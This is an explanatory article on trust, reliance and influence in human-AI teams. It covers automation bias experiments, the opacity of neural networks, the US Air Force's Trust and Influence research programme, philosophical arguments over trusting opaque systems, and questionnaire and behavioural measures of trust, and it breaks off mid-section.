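# Trust and influence in human-AI teams, and whether opaque AI decisions can be validated before deployment

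## What trust, influence and opacity mean, and how they became a research field

Research on trust and influence in human-AI teams studies how people decide whether to rely on an AI system and how the system affects their judgement. A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that depend on each other's work in a shared task, such as a radiologist with an image classifier or a pilot with an uncrewed aircraft flying alongside. The field grew out of studies of autopilots, alarms and plant controllers, and it draws on psychology, computer science and human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Unlike most older autopilots, many current AI systems are opaque, meaning that people can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow how the system gets from one to the other. This makes it hard to establish before deployment how the system will behave in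 a case nobody has tried.

Suppose a driver on the way home gets a dashboard message telling her to pull over because of possible engine trouble, but the ordinary gauges all read normal. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka gave volunteers a version of this choice. It illustrates the difference between trust, trustworthiness and reliance, which people tend to confuse in everyday speech. The driver's trust is an attitude, the expectation that the computer will help her reach a goal (getting home with a working engine) when the outcome is uncertain and she could come to harm. The computer's trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify her trust, such as good sensors and a low rate of false warnings, and doesn't depend on what she thinks. Reliance is acting on the advice, which she does if she pulls over.

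The three do not always go together. She may have little trust in the computer but stop anyway because the street is safe and engines are expensive, or she may trust it but drive on because the neighbourhood frightens her. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Influence is any change that a message, person or machine makes to someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions. The message therefore influences her even if she ignores it, because she will probably listen to the engine for the rest of the trip.

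### Two accounts of trust

Most studies of trust in AI use a definition from one of two papers, which differ on what kind of thing trust is.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) discusses trust between people at work, at a time when American firms were replacing supervisors with self-directed teams. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. This willingness depends partly on the truster's temperament, which the paper calls the propensity to trust, and partly on the other party's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, benevolence is wanting to do the truster good apart from any profit in it, and integrity is holding to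 principles that the truster finds acceptable. The paper gives the example of a junior employee choosing a mentor. A manager may be highly skilled and honest but have no attachment to the employee, and might then use a mistake the employee confided to benefit the company at the employee's expense.

Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust him with bad news. A worker may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts if he knows that a manager would punish any betrayal. Both distinctions apply well to machines. An image classifier that fails on every dark photograph is predictable, but users wouldn't trust it with one. An operator ordered to use a system relies on it whether or not she trusts it. Their definition of trust is harder to apply to machines because it covers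 only parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. Whether a machine can be an object of trust at all therefore remains in dispute.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, wrote with machines in mind. The engineer Thomas Sheridan had suggested in the 1970s and 1980s that trust might govern people's dealings with automation much as it governs their dealings with each other, and by 2004 there were enough experiments to review. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They name three kinds of information that support it:

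- Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably it has done it so far.
- Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within what they intended.

They match these to ability, integrity and benevolence respectively. The match is looser for integrity and benevolence, because an algorithm has no principles and any goodwill is the designer's.

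The disagreement is over where trust belongs in a chain that Lee and See borrow from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, while the willingness that Mayer and colleagues describe is an intention, one link later. The distinction matters because other factors intervene at every link. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because she has no time to switch it on or has more confidence in her own skill. A researcher who observes only whether she switched it on has measured her reliance, and cannot infer her trust from that alone.

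Lee and See's other lasting contribution is their treatment of calibration, which plots trust against the system's real capability. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where it matches capability. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. Trust can match a system's average capability but still be wrong in particular situations. Suppose a car's camera identifies obstacles correctly 90 per cent of the time by day and 60 per cent at night, and a driver makes half her trips in the dark. If she expects it to be right 75 per cent of the time on every trip, her trust matches its average performance but is too low by day and too high at night. Lee and See therefore add resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is whether trust reflects the particular function in use and the current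 conditions. Fully calibrated trust matches what the system can do both overall and in the situation at hand.

### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways the use of automation goes wrong: misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course until it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Abuse is the fault of designers and managers, who automate whatever they can without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator to do the remaining tasks.

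False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, often because designers ignore how rare the condition is. Suppose a serious engine fault occurs on one trip in a thousand, and a warning system catches 99 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on only 1 per cent of healthy trips. Over 100,000 trips, the 100 with faults produce 99 true alarms, and the 99,900 healthy ones produce 999 false alarms. About nine alarms in ten are false, so a driver who learns to distrust the warning has good reason to, even though the manufacturer can honestly advertise 99 per cent accuracy.

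Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and to miss problems it has not flagged. In the 1990s, Skitka and her colleague Kathleen Mosier divided the resulting mistakes into two types. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the system did not flag it. A commission error is following the system's instruction without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats automation bias as a threat to human control of AI in general, because a person who follows the system despite contrary information no longer controls it in any useful sense.

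One of Skitka's experiments shows that trust and reliance can differ, because participants relied too much on an automated aid whose reliability they underrated. She gave 80 undergraduates a simulated flying task with a target to track, a map to watch and four gauges to monitor. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them that the aid could err and that the gauges never did. Over 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. When Skitka asked them afterwards how reliable the aid was at announcing events, their average answer was about 81 per cent, below the true figure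 of 94.

The result does not measure trust directly, because an estimate of reliability is strictly a belief rather than an attitude, and the students gave theirs just after watching the aid fail. Students with the aid also responded correctly to more of the 100 events than those without it (88.67 against 83.68), so the result is not a reason to remove the aid.

The car problem was part of Skitka's attempt to find out what they were doing wrong. In that scenario, and in parallel ones set in an aeroplane and a nuclear plant, she presented the computer's reading and the gauges' reading side by side, with the reliability of each. The bias disappeared. Volunteers tended to follow the more reliable source, although in the car they leaned towards pulling over if the neighbourhood was safe, whichever source recommended it. Skitka concludes that people with an aid stop looking at the gauges, rather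 than looking and then discounting what they see. That seems right, but the scenarios also had no joystick to hold and no time limit, which could account for some of the difference. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) is consistent with her conclusion. It finds that complacency, a lapse in monitoring, occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices and is not cured by simple practice.

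### Why a trained neural network is opaque

Skitka's volunteers could check the computer against the gauges. With a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, people would also like to check the reasoning, but this is difficult.

An ordinary program for the engine warning contains lines that an engineer wrote and can read, such as one that lights the lamp when oil pressure falls below a set value. A neural network has no such line and instead takes the sensor readings as a list of numbers, x, and does simple arithmetic on them. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the readings by its own weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a rule to the total, commonly one that turns negative totals into zero. Together, the layer's units compute h = max(0, Wx + b), where W is the table of weights and b is the list of constants. The next layer does the same with h as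 its input.

Training starts with random weights. A training program feeds the network an example with a known answer, measures the error in its output, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce that error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It repeats this many times. Developers choose the data, the arrangement of layers and the measure of error, but not the weights. In this sense, machine learning systems make predictions from data without explicit programming, as *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes them.

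Afterwards the developers can print out every weight, and the printout tells them little. A weight of 0.037 stands for nothing in particular, and the rule that the network has learned lies in how thousands or billions of weights act together. Many different rules also fit the same examples. If most of the faulty engines in the training data came from one workshop, whose sensors read slightly high, the network might learn to recognise the workshop. It would then score very well on test data from the same source and fail on the next customer's cars. Researchers who inspect networks from the inside can recover parts of such a rule, though not yet the whole of it in a form that a certifier could check. (Secrecy is a separate matter. A firm that hides a readable program could publish it tomorrow.)

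Opacity directly weakens one of Lee and See's bases for trust, an understanding of the automation's process. They expect an operator to trust automation whose algorithms she can understand, but with a neural network she mostly has to infer the process from the performance. Purpose is also a less reliable basis than it seems, because it describes what the developers wanted from training, and in the workshop example training produces something else. The operator is then left with the track record as her basis for trust. Lee and See cite research on trust between people which found that trust with a single basis was volatile, and that trust based only on a person's reliability was more fragile than trust that included an understanding of motives.

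A track record is also less informative the more the case at hand differs from the cases it covers. Engineers use the term operating domain for the stated conditions under which a system should work and for which its evidence holds. Distribution shift occurs when the cases in use differ from those in training or testing, as when the engine monitor is trained on data from temperate summers and then used in an Arctic winter. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need in real conditions. Neural networks are hard to verify because developers often use them for tasks where nobody can write down the specification. One way around this is run-time assurance, in which a simpler, checked component monitors the unproven one and takes over before the system crosses a safety limit. For the engine, this could be a fixed temperature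 cut-off. The developer then has to assemble the available evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

### The Air Force programme and its neighbours

Armed forces have used autopilots and missile guidance for decades, but Konaev and colleagues found in 2021 that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI directly studied trust in machines. Most tried to "build trust into the system" by making it more explainable or robust. That makes the system more trustworthy, but people may not trust it more as a result.

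The Trust and Influence programme of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR), which funds basic research for the US Air Force and Space Force, is an exception. Around 2012, under Joseph Lyons, its stated aim was an empirical foundation for "the science of reliance and contemporary influence". AFOSR's *Trust and Influence* page at the time listed the psychological effects of air power, non-lethal weapons and cyber operations as part of influence. The office wanted to know both why an airman believes a machine and why a foreign population believes a message, which explains why it paired trust with influence. A later version of the page put properly calibrated trust in mixed human-machine teams at the centre of the trust half, and listed deterrence and counter-terrorism under influence.

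*Research Interests of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research*, AFOSR's 2026 call for proposals, sets out the current terms. The trust half covers how trust forms and lasts, and how people repair it, among humans and "intelligent agents, machines, algorithms", with a particular interest in scattered teams and teams of teams. AFOSR asks for studies of social cues such as voice, appearance and personality, and for measures that track trust in real time. It also invites new theories of trust that take psychological safety into account. The influence half covers how information, through social media and other channels, changes what populations believe and do over short and long campaigns, and what makes people more susceptible or resilient. Work on disinformation qualifies only if it examines the wider information environment or a campaign across several channels.

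Awards across the whole call are typically $100,000 to $300,000 a year, and most last three years. That is enough to fund a university group and a series of experiments, but not to deploy a system.

Applications for the programme's funding were briefly interrupted in 2026. AFOSR announced that it had closed the previous call, *Research Interests of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research* (2025), on 23 March 2026 because of a new mandatory review process under Executive Order 14332, on the oversight of federal grantmaking. Anyone who had applied from 18 March onwards had to apply again. The new call, which includes Trust and Influence, was meant to ensure that awards align with the Department of War's priorities.

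Computational Cognition and Machine Intelligence, described in the same document, covers the machine side of teaming and leaves the human side mainly to Trust and Influence. AFOSR wants machines that give falsifiable recommendations and fully communicate their uncertainty. It prefers "white-box" methods and excludes "purely empirical black-box approaches lacking practical convergence guarantees or interpretable foundations". A proposal to test an opaque model at length and report how often it was right would therefore not qualify. Deep learning is not entirely excluded, because AFOSR still welcomes theoretically justified advice on how to use less transparent systems. Symbiotic Systems, a related area, studies the thresholds at which an automated system's speed or complexity overwhelms human judgement.

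These are practical questions for the Air Force in 2026. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall expects simulations and exercises to be key to operators' trust in the uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) adds that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. At a September conference covered in *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026), Michael Hiatt of Epirus, a counter-drone firm with a product to sell, said that operators must already trust the system when a drone attack leaves them only seconds to respond.

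## Arguments about whether an opaque system can deserve trust

An operator who will have only seconds to respond to a drone attack must decide beforehand whether to trust the system that advises her. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether she could have good grounds for trusting an opaque system. Some think no test result could justify her trust, and others think good enough test results would justify it on their own.

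### Prediction without understanding

Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works* argues that AI lacks the qualities that would make it worthy of trust. To trust another party, according to the essay, we must be able to predict what it will do and expect it to follow norms we share. The essay argues that a network with trillions of parameters meets neither condition, because nobody can work out why it does what it does, and it doesn't adjust its behaviour to ethical norms or to what others think of it. In the essay's example, a child runs into the road and a self-driving car must either hit the child or swerve and endanger its passengers. A human driver could explain her choice afterwards, but nobody could find the car's reasons by looking through its parameters.

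The example shows that the car's choice is hard to explain, which is different from being hard to predict. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, points out that heart patients check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker and gradually come to trust the device, without learning how it works. Shen argues that the ability to run a system at will, on inputs of one's choosing, is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and that the ability to read its workings is neither. A trained model gives the same output whenever it gets the same input and the same random seed, so an evaluator can probe it in a way that nobody can probe a person. She collects what Shen calls behaviour certificates, meaning any evidence of how the model behaves, from test scores to mathematical proofs. She then estimates

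P(the model does what the user needs | the certificates).

This only partly answers the essay, because a system can be repeatable without being predictable. Running the car's software a thousand times on one scene shows what it does in that scene, but perhaps very little about what it would do in the same scene in the rain. Shen accepts that evaluators without samples of the real conditions have to infer the model's behaviour from other data, and evaluators usually lack those samples before deployment. But the essay also has a problem, because it calls AI unpredictable while complaining that AI's picture of the world is static, and a static system is easier to test than one that changes with the people around it.

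The comparison with the human driver also overstates how well people can explain their decisions. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* notes that the brain is a black box too, that people rationalise their decisions after the fact, and that medicine has been practised despite this for millennia. The difference, according to the paper, is that a patient can question a doctor. This is useful even if the doctor's account of her thinking is partly invented, because the patient can check the facts in it and mention one that the doctor missed.

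Language models can answer questions about their advice too, although whether their answers match the computation behind it is a separate, empirical matter.

### Trusting and merely relying

If machines cannot have norms, no amount of testing could meet the essay's demand for shared ones. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) compares a burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday with a patient whose doctor has treated his chronic illness for 15 years. Both men rely on someone, but only the patient trusts the person he relies on. For the philosophers Annette Baier and Karen Jones, trust involves an expectation of goodwill, which the burglar lacks. Other philosophers hold that trust places an obligation on the trusted person, who is to blame if she fails to meet it. A machine has no goodwill, and when a diagnostic system misses a fatal illness, people blame its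 designers, the doctor or the hospital. Hatherley concludes that we can rely on AI, as we rely on the sun to rise, but cannot trust it.

Ryan (2020) reaches the same conclusion in *In AI We Trust* and also worries that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who make and use it. Much of the case depends on the possibility of betrayal, which many philosophers think distinguishes trust from reliance. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) follows Baier in holding that betrayal involves self-interest and an intention to harm, so a robot can disappoint us but not betray us. This definition seems too strict even for people, since a friend who forgets to collect a child from school betrays the parents' trust without meaning any harm.

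Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, offer the best reply. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and argue that having a function is enough to create obligations. For example, a heart should pump blood, and a diagnostic system should detect disease. They borrow the philosopher Katherine Hawley's example of a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You may predict that he will do so tomorrow, and be disappointed if he doesn't, but you have no right to feel betrayed because he never owed you a sandwich. If obligation is what separates trust from reliance, we can trust a machine with a function rather than merely rely on it, since there are facts about what it should do.

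The weakness of this reply is that the maker usually chooses the function. Critics raised the case of YouTube's recommender, which might fulfil its function of keeping people watching while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion answer that it would be trustworthy at keeping people watching but not at preventing conspiracy theories. Their answer is consistent, but it means that a user learns little from hearing that a system is trustworthy unless she also knows what it is trustworthy at and for whom.

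The dispute also affects what developers can consistently claim. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) ties honesty to trust rather than mere reliance. It argues that a safety case cannot rest both on preventing a system from being an agent, as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes for his "Scientist AI", and on making it honest.

### Trust in a particular contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) avoids much of this difficulty by requiring people to say what they trust a system to do. It treats all trust in AI as trust that a system will keep a particular contract, such as classifying X-rays correctly or treating two groups alike. A person trusts a model to keep a contract if she believes it can and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. The model is trustworthy if it can in fact keep the contract. The word "contract" also implies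 that the developer has an obligation, which puts the blame on the developer, as Ryan wants.

Trust is warranted, in their sense, only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If a doctor trusts a diagnostic model because its screen looks professional, making the model worse would leave her trust unchanged, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. Researchers could test for this by measuring users' trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. The more users' trust changes with the model's quality, the more of it is warranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) accordingly distinguishes warranted trust from appropriate trust, which can match a system's quality by luck.

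The experiment does not capture rare failures, which matter in safety-critical work. Users will probably notice if researchers make a model fail on every tenth case, but their trust will not change if it fails on one case in a million, even though that change could be decisive for an aircraft's safety.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding a model's reasoning and finding it acceptable. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, which must be evaluated on cases that match those the user will face. Users of an opaque system have to rely mainly on extrinsic trust.

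### The case for models people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would rather keep intrinsic trust possible. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that high-stakes decisions should use readable models, for three reasons. People making these decisions need to know what a model computes. A second model that explains the first cannot reliably show them, because an explanation that matched the original everywhere would be the original. Readable models are also often as accurate as opaque ones.

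Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 entries about each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, independently of each other, the share of forms with at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. COMPAS also doesn't take into account the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

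An algorithm called CORELS found those rules by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The constant λ sets the penalty for complexity. At λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, and Rudin accepts that readable models can take more effort to build.

COMPAS is a weaker example than it looks, though, because it is secret rather than opaque. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The fact that a short list can match COMPAS therefore doesn't show that one can match a neural network.

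Later comparisons using machine learning models mostly find that readable models perform slightly worse than opaque ones. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box scored 0.917 and a readable model 0.900 on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The readable model therefore misranked 100 pairs in every thousand, and the black box 83. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model whose every prediction is a weighted average of known cases. Its accuracy across 55 datasets was 82.88 per cent, within 0.2 per cent of the opaque original. A user can inspect the weights, but a neural network still determines which cases count as similar.

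*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a reason to expect that readable models lose little accuracy. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and some of them may be simple. All this evidence concerns data in tables, however, and has little bearing on language models or a drone's vision. Rudin believes that developers can build some readability into vision models without losing accuracy, but her proposed rule doesn't depend on this, because it would ban a black box only where an equally accurate readable model exists. The rule leaves open what would justify a black box where there is no such model.

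### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued influentially in 2019 that evidence of benefit can justify using an opaque system, as it does for drugs that nobody fully understands. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (Chan, 2023) sets out his argument in order to rebut it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without knowing how it works. London considers this justified because the evidence shows that these drugs help. He also argues that theories about how a disease works can mislead doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer favoured removing as much tissue as possible, until clinical trials showed the theory to be wrong.

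Chan replies that a doctor prescribing lithium still knows why she chose it for this patient. She knows the diagnosis, who took part in the trials and how often the drug worked. With an opaque recommender, she doesn't know which facts about the patient affected the recommendation. Chan would therefore allow such systems only where the doctor can confirm the advice independently, or where the patient's condition is so bad that there is little to lose.

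This reply is effective against a system that picks any treatment for any patient, including combinations that no trial has covered. It is less effective against a system with one narrow task, such as detecting eye disease in adults with diabetes, because the doctor can know whom the trial included and how often the system was right. She knows much the same about lithium. *“Just” accuracy?* raises a separate objection, that fairness in allocating scarce medical resources requires explanations as well as accuracy. A patient refused an intensive-care bed may be owed a reason she can contest, even if the system has a very good record.

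A more serious problem with the comparison is that AI systems can change after they are tested. Lithium is the same substance in every hospital and every year, so old trials remain evidence about it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a doctor who enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before a software update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. Two hospitals that update their copies on local data can also get different diagnoses from the same findings. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better, and updates can also disrupt users' sense of when to rely on the system.

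Freezing the software would keep the old evidence relevant, but its inputs would still change. Hatherley's examples include new record-keeping software, a neighbourhood whose population changes, and a celebrity's diagnosis that leads many more people to get tested. A developer must therefore choose between a frozen system that may become outdated and an updated one whose track record comes partly from an earlier version. Drugs have a milder version of this problem, since bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics.

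### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Juan Durán offers a more developed defence of opaque systems. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argued that scientists may trust a computer simulation if it is a reliable process, and named four sources of evidence: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the history of successful and failed implementations, and expert knowledge. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends this "computational reliabilism" to machine learning. In his account, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it was produced by a reliable algorithm, meaning one that tends to produce true outputs most of the time. The evidence for reliability comes from technical performance, links to established science, and scrutiny by scientific and other communities.

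Durán uses one case to show that accuracy alone doesn't make a system reliable. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. When they randomly shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the network had evidently found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and no accepted science connects it to the shape of a face.

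That verdict is surely right, but it separates Durán from London, who puts empirical results above theory. Durán counts fit with existing theory as part of the evidence, so an opaque system that discovered something truly new would do well by London's standard but might do badly by Durán's. Durán also declines to say how to weigh the kinds of evidence when they conflict, which a certifier would need to know.

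Hatherley adds that if the more reliable party should prevail when a doctor and a system disagree, someone has to establish which is more reliable. The answer may differ between the whole population, the local community and patients with a particular disease. Durán accepts that reliability can be local. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' judgements.

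### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

Nearly everyone in these debates assumes that trust should match what a system can do. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that this goal suits only some decisions. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. She takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust matched the tool's ability to find the shorter path, but that is little evidence of whether she decided well. She might have done better to wait, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker.

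Some researchers argue that calibration assumes that somebody knows the correct answer, that the standard of correctness doesn't change, and that the options and goals are already settled. These assumptions hold in "small-world" problems, where people can list the possible states and outcomes, but not in "large-world" problems, where people are still working out what they want and the AI's advice may change it.

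Jacovi and colleagues could reply that the hiker trusted the tool to fulfil the wrong contract, since she needed a safe path rather than a short one. But she may not have known that until the storm broke, and this is the difficulty Benk and Sokol have in mind. Their objection limits calibration but does not refute it, and they say calibration remains useful for well-defined problems. An engine warning is close to such a problem, but advice on whether to launch a military operation is not.

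### What would change each side's mind

Rudin's test is whether any high-stakes application needs a fully black-box model. She had not found one after working on applications in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. A counterexample would be a task where skilled teams tried hard to build a readable model, but it was so much less accurate that using it would lead to more deaths.

London and Durán's arguments would be weaker if systems passed sound tests and then failed in use for reasons that someone who could read the model would have spotted. Rudin cites a neural network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the X-ray equipment rather than the illness. Such a case counts against their arguments only if better testing, such as on images from other hospitals, would also have missed the fault.

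If people could correctly predict what an opaque system will do in unfamiliar cases, that would count against the Scientific American article's argument. Shen's argument would be weaker if experienced users still could not tell when a system will fail.

Accuracy figures cannot change Hatherley's view, because it is about what trust is, but a machine with motives of its own might. Ryan's worry about responsibility is easier to test, because researchers can check whether people blame a manufacturer less when it calls its product trustworthy. Researchers can also test Kelp and Simion's claim that people may refuse to rely on accurate systems they don't trust. To change Benk and Sokol's view, evidence would have to show that better-calibrated trust leads to better decisions even when people begin without knowing what they want.

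## How trust is measured

Researchers measure trust using questionnaires, observed behaviour, and signals from the body or brain. Only questionnaires address trust directly, because trust is an attitude. Behaviour shows reliance, and a faster heartbeat could mean several things. Many researchers collect one of these kinds of evidence but draw conclusions that would require another.

### The 12-item questionnaire

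The most widely used questionnaire began as work for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) described it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, which aimed to base a trust scale on data rather than theory. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English first judged which words related to trust. Then 120 people from the university rated 96 words for how closely they related to trust or distrust. Another 30 people compared every pair among the 30 most strongly related words, and a clustering program grouped the words they found similar. Jian and colleagues used these groups to write 12 statements, which respondents rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system". Most researchers cite the journal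 version from 2000.

Nobody used a machine in these experiments, and only ten people compared the words with automated systems in mind. Participants rated words, not the whole statements that later respondents rate. Oddly, "loyalty" and "honor" were among the five words most closely related to trust in automated systems, and "I am familiar with the system" counts towards trust even though people can know a system well and distrust it.

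A more serious fault is that Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because ratings of the two had a correlation of about −0.95. But this correlation was across words. Words that one group of people rated close to trust were rated far from distrust by another group. This shows that "honesty" and "deception" have opposite meanings, but it does not rule out that someone could both trust and distrust the same machine.

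In *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues tested the scale on 1,485 Americans. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated car, one behaving well and the other badly. The bad chatbot said that 50 was bigger than 5,000, and the bad car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian. Trust scores were much higher for the good chatbot (4.57 on average) than for the bad one (2.00). But a model with a single dimension fitted the answers poorly (0.887 on an index where 0.95 or more is good), and one with separate trust and distrust dimensions fitted better (0.952). Across people, the correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70.

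This doesn't settle whether distrust is a separate attitude. The two-dimensional model still failed another standard test of fit, and Scharowski and colleagues accept that negatively worded statements can group together because of their wording. The question would be easier to answer if researchers had measured distrust more often.

 They cite an estimate that only 6 per cent of papers on human-AI interaction report it.

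Reporting separate scores for trust and distrust is still the safer practice, because a single score hides real differences between users. Suppose a newcomer to a chatbot answers 2 to all 12 statements, having little reason to trust or distrust it. An experienced user answers 6 to all of them, because she trusts it to write poems but distrusts its scientific references. Reversing the five distrust items and averaging all 12 gives 3.67 for the newcomer and 4.33 for the experienced user. Both scores suggest moderate trust, though the experienced user may be very well calibrated.

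### What questionnaire answers predict

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested whether scores on the 12-item scale predict what people intend to do. In one study, 270 people each read a short story about a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical app that had worked well or badly, then filled in the scale and said whether they would follow the system's recommendation. Models that included the trust score explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in participants' intentions. That is a very strong result, but they gave both sets of answers in one sitting, about a system they had never used.

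The link between self-reports and behaviour looks weaker. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation. This measure counts following both good and bad advice, so someone who trusts a system more may simply accept more of its mistakes.

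*Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes a 19-item questionnaire with separate parts for reliability, familiarity, understanding, trust and the developers' intentions. It also describes a scale on which people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will meet some criterion. These estimates are easier to compare with the robot's actual performance but, like the reliability estimates that Skitka's students gave, they are closer to beliefs than to attitudes.

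### Public surveys

Pollsters ask thousands of people a few questions about AI in general. A large representative sample can show how attitudes differ between countries or age groups, and repeating a question every year can show whether they are changing. Inferring behaviour from the answers is much harder. One respondent may be thinking of a chatbot and another of a self-driving car, and many people have to use systems they distrust for work. A survey also cannot show whether a fall in trust is a good thing, since that depends on how trustworthy the systems are.

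McGrath and colleagues measured people's general tendency to trust machines before having them read a story about a particular system. The correlation between this tendency and trust in the system was between 0.41 and 0.67 for people who read about a system that worked well, but between −0.09 and 0.15 for those who read about one that worked badly. A survey of this general tendency is therefore probably a better guide to who will try a new system than to who will keep using it after it fails.

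### Agreement, switching and the two-step design

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement fraction, the share of decisions in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. Its weakness is that the person might have given the same answer without advice.

Researchers get round this with a two-step design, which comes from earlier work on advice between people. The participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which she changes her answer to the AI's. For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice:

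|final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

If an engineer expects a part to last 100 hours, the AI predicts 140 and she settles on 130, the weight she gave the AI's prediction is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. None of these measures shows whether she was right to change her estimate.

The two-step design, in which participants answer before seeing any advice, also changes the behaviour it measures. Skitka concluded that people with an automated aid stopped looking at the gauges. Participants who must answer first have to look at them, so a two-step experiment could miss much of the automation bias that occurs when the advice is on the screen from the start.

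### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the two-step design to separate good switching from bad. They propose two measures:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases where the person was wrong and the AI right in which the person ends up right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases where the person was right and the AI wrong in which the person stays right.

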